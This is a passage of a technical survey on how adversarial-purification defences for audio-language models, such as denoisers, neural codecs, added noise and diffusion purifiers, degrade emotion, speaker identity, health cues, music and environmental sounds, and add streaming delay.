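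Compression can easily lose emotional cues at low bitrates. Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *AffectCodec* that these cues tend to vary slowly and take few numbers to describe, so preserving them should take few bits. But developers usually train neural codecs to match the fine detail of the spectrogram, and a codec can do that well while getting the movement of the pitch wrong.

### Emotion in denoised dialogue

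In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) tested the denoiser Demucs on MELD, a collection of short clips from the television comedy *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Combei passed each clip through a speech encoder with fixed weights, averaged the encoder's vectors over the clip, and trained a small network to name the emotion. He repeated the procedure on clips cleaned with Demucs. He did this for every layer of three encoders, because some layers hold more emotional information than others.

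The score is the weighted F1. For a single emotion, such as anger, precision $P$ is the share of the clips labelled angry that really are angry, and recall $R$ is the share of angry clips that the network finds. They combine as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the weighted F1 averages this over the emotions in proportion to how common they are.

Combei reports "a consistent degradation of performance across all acoustic models". His layer-by-layer results for the encoder XLS-R support this. Its best layer scored 48.9 on the original clips, while the best layer on denoised clips scored 46.6. Scores fell at 45 of its 49 layers, by 1.5 points on average. An encoder already tuned to recognise emotion dropped from 46.6 to 42.8 at what had been its best layer.

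The third encoder, wav2vec-BERT, fits the claim less well. Denoising lowered the score at 19 of its 25 layers, but only by 0.6 points on average, and the best score at any layer rose from 48.0 to 48.8. That gain could easily be chance, because the test set has only about 1,100 clips and the highest of 25 scores is partly due to luck. The loss is probably real for the other two encoders and close to zero for this one.

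Combei suggests that Demucs removed subtle non-verbal sounds along with the noise, but he didn't test this. Another of his results points to a different cause. He also transcribed the clips with Whisper and predicted the emotion from the text alone, and denoising lowered the best score from 51.7 to 48.8. Missing sighs can hardly explain that drop, since transcripts seldom include them. Demucs must have damaged some of the words as well. (Combei notes that its developers trained it to separate music, so a denoiser made for speech might do better.)

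The losses are small partly because the emotion classifier seems to have been trained on denoised clips. An audio-language model that had not been trained on Demucs output might show larger losses.

### Emotion at low bitrates

Meng and colleagues measured both emotion recognition and word recognition after the same compression, so their results show directly how much the two losses can differ. They trained three emotion classifiers, ran them on speech before and after compression, and calculated the relative drop in F1. The table shows the average drop on CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak fixed sentences in six emotions, along with Whisper's WER on the same collection. AffectCodec is their own codec.

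| Codec | Bitrate | Emotion score lost | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| DAC | 1.5 kbps | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| X-Codec | 1.5 kbps | 26.7% | 5.1% |
| AffectCodec | 1.5 kbps | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| DAC | 3 kbps | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| X-Codec | 3 kbps | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| AffectCodec | 3 kbps | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| DAC | 6 kbps | 3.2% | 1.1% |
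| AffectCodec | 6 kbps | 1.2% | 1.8% |

At 1.5 kbps, X-Codec, which was designed to preserve the features that identify words, had a word error rate (WER) of about 5% but lost more than a quarter of the emotion score. AffectCodec, which reserves 3 of every 15 bits for emotion, lost less than half as much of the score at the same bitrate, but its WER was more than twice as high. An operator who chose between the two by WER would pick the one that does more harm to emotion.

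The losses depend heavily on the recordings. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues with four emotions, X-Codec at 1.5 kbps lost only 9.1%. CREMA-D's sentences are emotionally neutral, so a classifier must rely on the voice alone. In IEMOCAP's dialogues, the words may also reveal the emotion, and four emotions are easier to distinguish than CREMA-D's six.

In *AffectCodec*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2026) present a second codec with that name and also test conventional codecs at 6 kbps. On CREMA-D, the emotion classifier's F1 fell from 0.594 to 0.433 with Opus, 0.428 with AAC and 0.405 with MP3, relative losses of 27% to 32%. In the *NoLACE* test, Opus at 6 kbps added only about one error per hundred words on clear audiobook speech, so counting only word errors would again make the setting look mild.

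These figures need some caution because several rows of Shi and colleagues' results repeat one another's values to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. But the two studies roughly agree where they overlap, at 6 kbps. EnCodec lowered the emotion score by 16% in Shi and colleagues' test and 14% in Meng and colleagues', while DAC lowered it very little in both. Neither study tested MP3 or Opus at 32 kbps, where transcripts are almost unaffected, so it is still unclear how mild conventional compression affects the emotion score.

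### Traits that need more codebooks

Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, looked at a wider range of cues. They rebuilt speech from 17 neural codecs using only the first codebook, then the first two, and so on. Automatic classifiers judged seven traits in each version: sex, age group, accent, voice quality, emotion, speech flow (such as stuttering and repetition) and non-verbal sounds. The researchers then measured how often each classifier made the same decision as on the original recording. To discount agreement by luck, they used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

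$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A trait's depth is the point in the stack of codebooks at which $\kappa$ first reaches 90% of its value with all the codebooks. With $K$ codebooks in total, a trait that reaches this level at codebook $k$ has a depth of $(k-1)/(K-1)$.

Sex needed the fewest codebooks on average, followed by speech flow. Emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds came next, and voice quality and age group needed the most. Differences within a trait were sometimes as large as those between traits. Laughter had a depth of about 20%, compared with 50% to 60% for sneezes and coughs. Fear, disgust and surprise needed more codebooks than anger or sadness, and Irish and South African accents needed more than widely represented ones. Lee and colleagues think the rarer emotions and accents are probably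 scarce in the codecs' training data.

Depth can be converted into a purifier setting. EnCodec's 32 codebooks use 0.75 kbps each, for a total of 24 kbps. Prescott and colleagues found that compression to about 4.5 kbps, or six codebooks, undid most of the transcription errors caused by a faint attack. Six codebooks correspond to a depth of 16%, which is less than even laughter needs on average. A cough would need 17 to 20 codebooks, or about 13 to 15 kbps. These depths are averages over 17 designs, so EnCodec's own thresholds may differ, but they suggest that a codec purifier set by its effect on transcripts will usually be too strong to preserve the finer voice cues.

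The method can't distinguish a cue that the codec removed from one that the classifier failed to recognize. A codec with few codebooks makes speech sound unnatural, and a classifier that wasn't trained on such speech may change its decision even if a person would still hear a cue such as a laugh. Depth is also relative to each codec's own best result, so a codec that preserves a trait badly at every setting can still have a low depth. The emotion test used only 600 clips from ten speakers.

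### Recognising the speaker

An assistant that recognises voices can open the right person's calendar or refuse a purchase by a stranger. Speaker verification compares a new recording with one the user made earlier and accepts it if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine users but accepts fewer impostors. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine users rejected equals the share of impostors accepted.

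*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports the equal error rate (EER) of a widely used verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, after one to three steps of the diffusion purifier AudioPure. The test used 4,000 pairs of VoxCeleb recordings, and in half of the pairs both recordings were of the same speaker.

| Diffusion steps | EER, no attack | EER, attacked |
|---|---|---|
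| 0 | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% |

At these rates, the verifier would wrongly reject genuine speakers in 25 of 2,000 pairs without purification, 58 after one step, and 128 after three. The researchers made one step their default because it damages the recording least. The table also supports that choice because extra steps weakened protection against this attack. After two steps, the EER was 4.70% on attacked recordings and 4.35% on recordings with no attack, so nearly all the errors by then came from the purifier itself.

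Most of the damage came from the noise that AudioPure adds. When the researchers left out the removal step, the EER without an attack was 2.80%, almost the same as with that step included. Plain white noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave 2.95%, and doubling its amplitude gave 4.35%. AudioPure and the white noise at 0.01 both more than doubled the EER, though neither had worsened Whisper's transcripts of LibriSpeech. The speaker test used VoxCeleb, which is a harder collection than LibriSpeech, but a purifier that doesn't worsen transcripts can evidently still make a voice much harder to recognise.

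Among the codecs, DAC raised the EER only to 1.70%, SpeechTokenizer to 2.50%, and AcademiCodec to 5.35%. But DAC also did little to weaken the attacks, leaving an EER of 18.85% on the attacked recordings.

A purifier can be trained to preserve a particular cue. A network trained to choose the noise so that the speaker stayed recognisable gave an EER of 1.75% without an attack and 4.45% with one. This removed about two-thirds of the harm that AudioPure did to ordinary users, but gave slightly weaker protection. The training rewarded only speaker similarity, so the network could still mask other cues, such as a sob. A more accurate verifier also helps. The best of the four tested had an EER of 0.20% before this purification and 0.35% after it, still far below ECAPA-TDNN's rate on untouched speech.

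Okocha and Grant ran the same kind of test on their African-accented conversations. DAC's EER was zero at every bitrate, while EnCodec's rose from 0.3% at 24 kbps to 2.0% at 3 kbps. Codecs with almost the same WER could differ greatly in how well they preserved identity. SemantiCodec at 1.40 kbps had a WER of 35.9% and an EER of 0.1%, while FocalCodec at its standard setting had a WER of 34.9% and an EER of 4.1%. The smallest version of WavTokenizer had the highest EER, at 16.1%.

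The EERs of zero probably understate the error in everyday use. The number of comparisons is the square of the number of recordings (about 2,400 for 49 recordings, and 64 for eight), which suggests that Okocha and Grant compared every compressed recording with every original, including its own. Matching a recording with a compressed copy of itself is much easier than recognising a speaker from different words recorded on another day. On short recordings of names, which give a verifier less speech to compare, DAC's EER was between 0.8% and 1.0%, and EnCodec's was between 1.4% and 3.2%.

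The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking. With an older statistical method, the same WavTokenizer recordings had an EER of 2.4%, while FocalCodec's ranged from 14% to 27% instead of 4% to 11%. An operator should measure the loss with the verifier that the assistant uses.

### Signs of Alzheimer's disease

Hesitation, pauses and changes in the voice can be signs of illness, and researchers have tried to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. The standard dataset is the Pitt Corpus, in which people describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. It has an original and a denoised version, each with the same 309 recordings of people with Alzheimer's and 243 of healthy people. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used the two versions to test whether denoising changes a model's predictions.

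Five audio-language models classified the recordings without training examples. Only Moonshot's Kimi-Audio did reliably better than chance on most of the collections. Its F1 for healthy people fell from 0.66 on the original recordings to 0.45 on the denoised ones, while its F1 for people with Alzheimer's rose from 0.67 to 0.73. When the model also received a transcript, denoising lowered its F1 for healthy people from 0.67 to 0.23.

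Because the number of people in each group is known, one can work backwards from the two F1 scores to the approximate number of people in each group that the model diagnosed with the disease:

| Input to Kimi-Audio | Healthy people diagnosed (of 243) | Patients diagnosed (of 309) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sound | 64 | 189 | 67% |
| Denoised sound | about 160 | about 270 | 64% |
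| Original sound and transcript | 50 | 167 | 65% |
| Denoised sound and transcript | about 208 | about 289 | 59% |

The denoiser shifted the model's answers towards Alzheimer's much more than it reduced their overall accuracy. On sound alone, accuracy dropped by only 3 points, but the number of healthy people misclassified as having the disease more than doubled. When the model also had a transcript, that number quadrupled, so the transcript did not protect against the change in the sound.

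A second pair of collections, made from 237 of the same recordings, showed the same pattern. The F1 for healthy people was 0.71 on unprocessed sound and 0.54 on denoised sound. Giving the model one labelled example from each group reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. Sun and colleagues couldn't say what caused the shift, partly because the makers of the denoised versions never published their method. The processing may have left gaps or rough edges that resemble symptoms.

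No voice assistant should diagnose dementia from casual conversation, and Kimi-Audio was wrong a third of the time even on original recordings. The study is still a useful warning that operators should check whether a purifier shifts answers in one direction, since average accuracy can stay almost level while one group of users gets all the errors.

The other four models' results had less room to get worse. For example, Qwen2-Audio classified nearly everyone as healthy, and Audio Flamingo 3 classified nearly everyone as ill. A purifier could hardly make such answers worse, so a test on either model would have shown little or no decline.

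### How much today's models use the voice

The same problem affects tests of emotion. If a model scores $a$ on a task where guessing would score $c$, a purifier that destroys every useful cue should lower the score by only about $a - c$. Any purifier will therefore appear to do little damage when tested on a model that doesn't use tone of voice.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through several models to find where it is lost. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispered. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the model's internal vectors, then tested it on a speaker excluded from its training data. They also asked the models to describe the tone. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

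| Model | Style readable in the encoder | Style named correctly in the answer | Whispering named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | about 82% | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| Chroma | about 85% | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | about 84% | 53.7% | 93.9% |

All three encoders captured the style well. In Qwen2-Audio, it was still about 78% to 80% readable in the language model's layers, but the model's answers barely reflected it. When "Go to hell!" was spoken in seven styles, Qwen2-Audio described six of them as angry or disgusted. Koduru and colleagues estimate that its descriptions of tone depend 97.7% on the words, compared with 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Their measure exaggerates the influence of words because the recordings contain many more sentences than styles, but the gap between the two models remained after they corrected for this.

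The two Qwen models have nearly identical encoders and similar language models. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's additional training in producing speech, which would favor retaining information about how people sound.

This matters for much of the evidence on purification, because Djanibekov and colleagues, and in part Jin and colleagues, measured ordinary answers with Qwen2-Audio. A purifier that turned every whisper into a flat monotone would barely have changed their chat scores. With Qwen2.5-Omni, it could ruin nearly all of the model's correct answers about whispering. Noise, smoothing and resampling hardly changed Qwen2.5-Omni's chat score, but the questions in that test seldom depended on tone. The model that seems most robust to purification may therefore have the most paralinguistic ability to lose.

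Even the better models have struggled with subtler emotions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models with LISTEN, a benchmark that separates emotional words from emotional delivery. When actors spoke neutral sentences with feeling, five models identified the emotion from the sound alone only 16.5% to 34.9% of the time. Uniform guessing would score 12.5%, and always choosing the most common emotion would score 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, narrowly ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni the neutral transcript as well lowered its score from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because it then relied more on the words and less on the voice.

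On laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds, the models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have got by always naming the most common emotion. Because these scores are already so low, testing these models on wordless sounds could not show much harm from a purifier, even one that removed every sigh. But the models all date from 2025 or earlier, and audio-language models have changed quickly since then.

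A more recent comparison shows how much a strong model can gain from hearing the speaker. For *GlobeAudio*, Tan and Zhang (2026) had native speakers write 5,637 multiple-choice questions about clips of unscripted YouTube speech in five languages and Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly from the audio and 72.0% from a Whisper transcript alone. The transcript is in effect the output of an extreme purifier that keeps most of the words and discards everything else.

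The 10.6-point drop includes the effects of lost voice cues, Whisper's transcription errors and any lost background sound. It was largest in Bengali, at 15.3 points, where transcription errors probably contributed a lot. In English, which Whisper transcribes much better, it was still 8.5 points. Tan and Zhang told the writers to favour questions that depend on sound, so the drop would be smaller on typical requests and close to zero for setting a timer. It would matter most in conversations where the assistant must notice that a user is joking, frightened or upset.

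## Music and environmental sound

A speech denoiser is designed to keep the voice and remove everything else. This suits a user who sets a timer beside a running tap, but not one who asks what that alarm is or which song is playing, because the denoiser removes the sound the question is about. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixes barking dogs, thunder and ticking clocks into recorded speech as interference, which makes sense because all six of its tasks concern the speech. But an assistant needs the bark to answer a user who asks what kind of dog that is. A purifier normally alters the recording before any other program has interpreted the question, so it can't adjust its filtering to what the user is asking about.

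### A doorbell behind a voice

Suppose a doorbell rings while someone is talking, and the bell is 10 decibels quieter than the speech. A denoiser that multiplies parts of the spectrogram by a mask might give the speech a value of 1 and the bell a value of 0.1. The bell's level relative to the speech is then

$$-10 + 20\log_{10} 0.1 = -30\ \text{dB}$$

Masking reduces the bell from a tenth of the speech's power to a thousandth. In practice, the mask changes from moment to moment. Where the bell overlaps with a loud vowel at the same frequency, the mask stays near 1 and both sounds get through. A long chime can therefore turn into a few short tones that come and go with the speech and no longer resemble a bell.

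Mixing the denoised sound with the original in equal parts would restore the bell to 0.55 of its original amplitude, about 15 decibels below the speech. But, as with speech, it would also bring back part of any attack.

Spectral gating damages audio differently because it turns down steady sounds instead of isolating speech. It can leave a bark or a slammed door almost unchanged while making steady rain, an engine or a held organ note quieter.

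### How speech crowds out other sounds

Audio-language models already have difficulty with sounds that are quieter than a voice. Yin and colleagues asked three models to name the non-speech sounds in recordings that also contained speech. They scored the answers by mean average precision, which is higher when a model names the sounds present without naming others. Qwen3-Omni scored 44.4% with no speech and 31.3% with speech 10 decibels louder than the other sound. Fun-Audio-Chat fell from 36.3% to 21.3% even when the speech was 10 decibels quieter than the other sound. The doorbell in the example starts at the hardest level in this test, and the mask makes it another 20 decibels quieter.

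Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models*, found a similar imbalance when several sounds compete. They mixed a target sound with three others and had Qwen2-Audio choose the target's category from a list of twenty. It recognised speech 94% of the time when played alone and 64% in the mixtures. For the other nineteen categories, average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 6.7%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 77% to 7% for car horns and from 52% to 3% for alarms. Neither study tested a purifier in these experiments, but both suggest that sounds other than speech are easily missed when something makes them fainter.

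### Denoisers tested on sound and music questions

In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested four denoisers on audio inputs to Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o and Step-Audio-2-mini. Two denoisers used signal processing, one based on the short-time Fourier transform (STFT) and the other on wavelets, which split a sound into short pulses of different lengths. The other two, SEGAN and DFL, were neural networks. The models answered 300 multiple-choice questions each on music, environmental sound and speech. The tests on recordings with no added noise are the most useful for judging how denoising affects ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of answers that changed after denoising, averaged over the three models.

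| Denoiser | Music | Environmental sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet | 6.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| STFT | 7.9% | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| SEGAN | 12.2% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| DFL | 16.6% | 18.8% | 7.6% |

Denoising changed more answers about environmental sound than about speech in all twelve combinations of model and denoiser. Random variation in the answers can't explain much of this, because the researchers' own method, which removes noise from the model's internal vectors instead of the waveform, changed at most 1.3% of the answers about environmental sound.

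These figures overstate the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared each answer with the model's answer to the original recording and didn't check whether either was right. Some answers must have changed from wrong to right, especially since low-confidence wrong answers change easily. The loss in correct answers is probably about half the figures in the table, or less. For DFL, that could still mean several more wrong answers per hundred questions about environmental sound.

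Denoising didn't help on noisy music either. The three models were apparently tested on the same music questions. With noise 10 decibels louder than the recording and no denoising, they gave the same answer as on the clean version 76% to 84% of the time. No denoiser raised that rate for any model.

A perfect speech denoiser would also cause errors, because it would remove the background completely. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* approximates this by silencing only the background in audio for questions that depend on both speech and background sounds. The answers became less similar to the reference answers, apparently by more than when the researchers silenced the speech instead. The researchers attribute this to how easily a model can invent details to fit what someone is saying. If a denoiser removes the sound of a doorbell, an assistant may therefore describe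 some other plausible sound instead of reporting that it detected none.

No test has yet measured how a current speech denoiser affects the correctness of answers to open-ended questions. Such a test would run each recording with and without the denoiser, vary the loudness of the non-speech sound relative to the speech, and report results for music, environmental sound and mixtures separately. If denoising changes the correctness of about 15% of answers, 400 questions for each type of sound would usually be enough to detect a net drop in accuracy of 5 or 6 percentage points.

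### Added noise

White noise hides some sounds much more easily than others. Suppose the rain in a recording is 20 decibels quieter than the speech, and the purifier adds white noise 15 decibels quieter than the speech. Rain, like white noise, spreads over a wide range of frequencies, so it ends up about 5 decibels below the noise at nearly every frequency. A beep with the same power as the rain, but confined to a band 100 hertz wide, is still about 14 decibels above the noise in that band. Alarms, whistles and melodies should therefore remain audible in noise that hides rain, wind, applause or frying. White noise also sounds somewhat like rain, so a model might report rain in a recording that has none.

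In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on spoken keywords and environmental sounds as the noise increased. They used a small neural network, not an audio-language model. The network classified 10,000 noisy copies of each clip, and they counted the clip as correct only if the right label reliably received more than half of the classifications. Their published figures imply that they scaled every clip to an RMS amplitude of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio can be calculated from the noise level.

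| Noise, standard deviation | SNR | Keywords | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 52 dB | 92.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.005 | 46 dB | 92.6% | 68.5% |
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 92.7% | 68.2% |
| 0.02 | 34 dB | 92.1% | 65.5% |

Keyword accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on environmental sounds fell by 3 points, almost all of it at the last step. Results for environmental sounds varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so this drop could be chance. If the drop is real, noise starts to harm the recognition of environmental sounds at a level that doesn't affect keywords and is quieter than the 30 decibels that Peri and colleagues used as a defence.

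Larger models are clearly less accurate in much louder noise. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMAU and MMAR, two sets of multiple-choice questions that cover speech, environmental sound and music. They added white noise at 10 and 0 decibels, and in a separate test silenced randomly chosen tenth-of-a-second pieces that made up 40% or 60% of each recording. The table gives the accuracy with noise and with silencing, each averaged over its two levels.

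| Model and test | Original | White noise | Partly silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 73.4% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, MMAU | 74.8% | 67.2% | 63.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.5% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 54.2% | 46.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni, MMAR | 62.0% | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 57.8% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Noise lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Qwen3-Omni lost more accuracy than the older Qwen2.5-Omni on both tests, so a newer model isn't necessarily more tolerant of noise. The losses were larger on MMAR, whose questions require several steps of reasoning about mixed recordings. Mousavi and colleagues don't separate the results by type of sound, so the table can't show whether accuracy fell more on music or environmental sound than on speech.

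As a remedy, they also trained eight extra vectors, placed between the sound and the question, without changing the model itself. On noisy MMAR recordings, this raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 50.2% to 66.1%, above the untrained model's score on the original recordings. Part of the gain came from fewer refusals, since the untrained model declined to answer 13% of the questions even on the original recordings and the trained one declined almost none. Still, the accuracy gap between original and noisy recordings shrank from about 12 points to 3.

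### Filters and codecs

A lower sampling rate removes brightness before it affects melody. Resampling to 14,000 readings a second matters little for most sounds, but resampling to 8,000 removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Even the highest note on a piano has a fundamental frequency of only about 4,200 hertz, so nearly every tune would still be recognisable, but cymbals, breaking glass and many birdsongs would lose much of what identifies them.

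Codecs designed for speech represent other sounds poorly. At low bitrates, Opus uses a model of the throat and mouth, which doesn't describe a chord or an engine well. A neural codec trained only on speech has to reconstruct a violin from patterns learned from voices, so the result may sound voice-like or blurred.

EnCodec damaged non-speech sounds more than speech, even though its developers trained it on music and general sound as well as speech. A codec trained only on speech would probably damage non-speech sounds more. In Ivry's test at 3 kbps, questions about environmental sound made up only 45% of the total but accounted for about 85% of the net increase in Qwen2-Audio's errors. At 1.5 kbps, on a separate set of recordings, Qwen2-Audio's errors rose most on music, by 10.5 percentage points, while MiniCPM-o's rose most on environmental sound, by 6.2 points.

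Ivry also asked Qwen2-Audio open questions about 473 recordings of everyday sounds. The share of answers that exactly matched a reference fell from 31.5% to 29.8% at 1.5 kbps and to 30.7% at 12 kbps. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The scoring counted shared words, so "automobile" would be scored as wrong if the reference was "car". This method may be too crude to detect a modest loss.

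### One score for several kinds of sound

A benchmark's average can stay respectable while performance on one kind of sound collapses. If a share $w_k$ of the questions belongs to category $k$, and purification lowers that category's score by $\Delta_k$, the average falls by

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

If every question counts equally, speech makes up 40% of the AIR-Bench Chat score and the other three categories 20% each. The half-point drop that Djanibekov and colleagues measured with their denoiser could therefore come from a loss of 0.8 in each of the other three categories and none on speech, or from a loss of nearly 2.5 on music alone. A gain of 0.6 on speech would cancel a drop of 0.4 in each of the other three categories, leaving the overall score unchanged.

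Djanibekov and colleagues published only the average. Separate scores would also have been imprecise, because their test had only about 40 questions on music. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two averages of 40 scores has a standard error of 0.45, so only a drop of about 0.9 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Running the whole benchmark would reduce the smallest detectable drop to about 0.3 points.

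Ivry's results show the problem in practice. Besides EnCodec, he tested a method that saves space by deleting one-second pieces of the recording. The two methods raised Qwen2-Audio's overall error rate by almost the same amount:

| Treatment | All questions | Speech | Environmental sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec at 3 kbps | 2.6 points | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Deleting 12% of the recording | 2.5 points | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

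An operator who looked only at the first column would consider them interchangeable. Losses can be even larger in finer categories. On *MMSU*, EnCodec at 1.5 kbps raised MiniCPM-o's errors by 3.0 points overall but by 20.2 points on detecting non-verbal sounds. That category had only 94 questions, so the true increase could be anywhere from 5 to 33 points. But Ivry had chosen the category beforehand using separate recordings, so the large increase isn't just the result of picking the worst of many categories after seeing the scores.

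Guessing from the text of a question can also hide losses. *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a harder successor to MMAU, includes a test that replaced the recordings with noise. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, but Audio Flamingo 3's fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. Random guessing would score 23.4%. A purifier that destroyed every sound would therefore seem to lower Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by less than 5 points. *MMAR* (2025) reports a similar check in which Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly above chance on noise, even though reviewers had tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

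Audio Flamingo 3's losses in the *AnchorPrompt* table are small, but some of this apparent tolerance of noise probably comes from good guesses. When Mousavi and colleagues gave the model complete silence, it still chose an answer to every MMAU question, while Qwen3-Omni did so for 39%. A purification test should include a run on silence to show how much of the score depends on hearing anything.

### Matching the purifier to the question

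One possible remedy is to choose which sounds to keep based on the user's request. The *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a sound-editing model trained to remove a sound for one request and keep it for another. Yin and colleagues apply a similar idea to recordings before they reach an audio-language model. A language model classifies the user's written instruction as concerning speech, other sounds or both. The system then emphasises the matching part of the recording, or leaves the recording unchanged if the instruction concerns both. When speech was 10 decibels louder than the other sound, this raised Qwen3-Omni's score for naming sounds from 31.3% to 37.3%. On recordings without speech, it made almost no difference.

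Choosing the right part of the recording was harder for more varied questions. ChatGPT 5.2 classified 88.5% of questions about speech correctly but only 47.7% of those about other sounds. The smaller Qwen3-8B answered "both" to every question about other sounds. That mistake is harmless in Yin and colleagues' system because the recording passes through unchanged, but in a purifier it would let any attack in the recording through as well.

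Zhou and colleagues' method needs even more information in advance, because someone has to name the category of sound to listen for. The method steers the model's internal vectors towards that category, and it raised Qwen2-Audio's recognition of alarms in mixtures from 3% to 76%. It doesn't help a user who wants to know what a sound is.

With voice assistants, the question is usually part of the recording, so the system would have to transcribe it first and pass the text along with the other sounds. Separation may also pass the attack on to the model. One of the separators that Yin and colleagues tested gets the non-speech part by subtracting the cleaned speech from the original, which leaves everything the denoiser removed, including any perturbation. An attacker could make the system keep this part by asking about a background sound. The operator would then need a different purifier for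 the non-speech part, such as mild compression, and would have to test it against attacks separately.

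## Delay in streaming and full-duplex conversation

A purifier adds delay even if it barely changes the sound. With an assistant that waits for a complete request, the delay lengthens the silence before the answer. Timing matters more for a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time and must detect within a fraction of a second whether the user has finished, stopped to think or started to interrupt. It can't react to a sound until the purifier has processed it. Adding noise causes almost no delay, and a streaming denoiser or codec can keep the delay below a tenth of a second, but at least one diffusion purifier takes longer to run than the request lasts.

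### Where the delay comes from

Fu, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Latencies*, divide a denoiser's delay into algorithmic latency, the stretch of sound it needs before it can produce any output, and computational latency, the time it then spends computing. *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (2025) describes algorithmic latency as the delay that would remain on infinitely fast hardware. Part of it is the wait for a block of sound to fill. The rest is look-ahead, which means waiting for later sound that helps the denoiser to interpret the current block. Computing time depends on how fast the neural network runs and how many times the sound has to pass through it. The total delay is

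$$D = B + Lh + nc$$

Here $B$ is the block length, $L$ the number of look-ahead frames, $h$ the hop (the time between the starts of successive frames), $n$ the number of sequential passes through the network, and $c$ the time per pass.

A streaming purifier must also process audio as fast as it arrives. Its real-time factor is the computing time for one frame divided by the hop, $nc/h$, and if this exceeds 1, unprocessed frames pile up for as long as audio comes in. The largest version of Fu and colleagues' denoiser takes 25 milliseconds to process each 20-millisecond hop, a real-time factor of 1.25, so it would be one second behind by the end of a four-second request.

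Fu and colleagues warn that published real-time factors often come from tests on whole recordings. A graphics processor (GPU) can process many frames of a finished recording at once, but in a live conversation the frames arrive one at a time. An operator's real-time factor can therefore be well above the published one.

Waiting for a little more sound can improve accuracy more than using a larger network. On badly degraded recordings, Fu and colleagues' eight-layer version raised a recogniser's character accuracy from 81.3% to 83.1% with no look-ahead. One look-ahead frame raised it to 84.6% and added 20 milliseconds of delay. A twelve-layer version without look-ahead reached 83.3% and was too slow for live use on the GPU they tested.

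### Three purifiers worked through

The eight-layer version with one look-ahead frame has a total delay of 78 milliseconds, made up of 40 waiting for the first block, 20 waiting for the look-ahead frame and 18 computing.

A codec with 80-millisecond frames has to wait 80 milliseconds for each frame to fill. The neural codecs in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* had a real-time factor of at most 0.018 on whole recordings, which would mean at most about 1.4 milliseconds of computing per frame. Even if live processing took ten times as long, the wait and the computing together would take only about 94 milliseconds.

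A purifier that needs the whole utterance can't start until the user stops talking. If the request lasts four seconds and the purifier has a real-time factor of 0.05, the first word leaves the purifier 4.2 seconds after the user said it.

| Purifier | Filling the block | Look-ahead | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming denoiser | 40 ms | 20 ms | 18 ms | 78 ms |
| Codec, 80 ms frames | 80 ms | none | up to 14 ms | up to 94 ms |
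| Whole-utterance purifier, 4 s request | 4,000 ms | none | 200 ms | 4,200 ms |

These totals can overstate the delay a user notices. If an assistant already waits for the end of a request, the whole-utterance purifier adds only the last 0.2 seconds of the total. A streaming assistant normally processes speech while the user is talking, but with this purifier it has to do all of that work afterwards. The purifier disrupts a full-duplex model much more, because the model receives no audio until the user has stopped.

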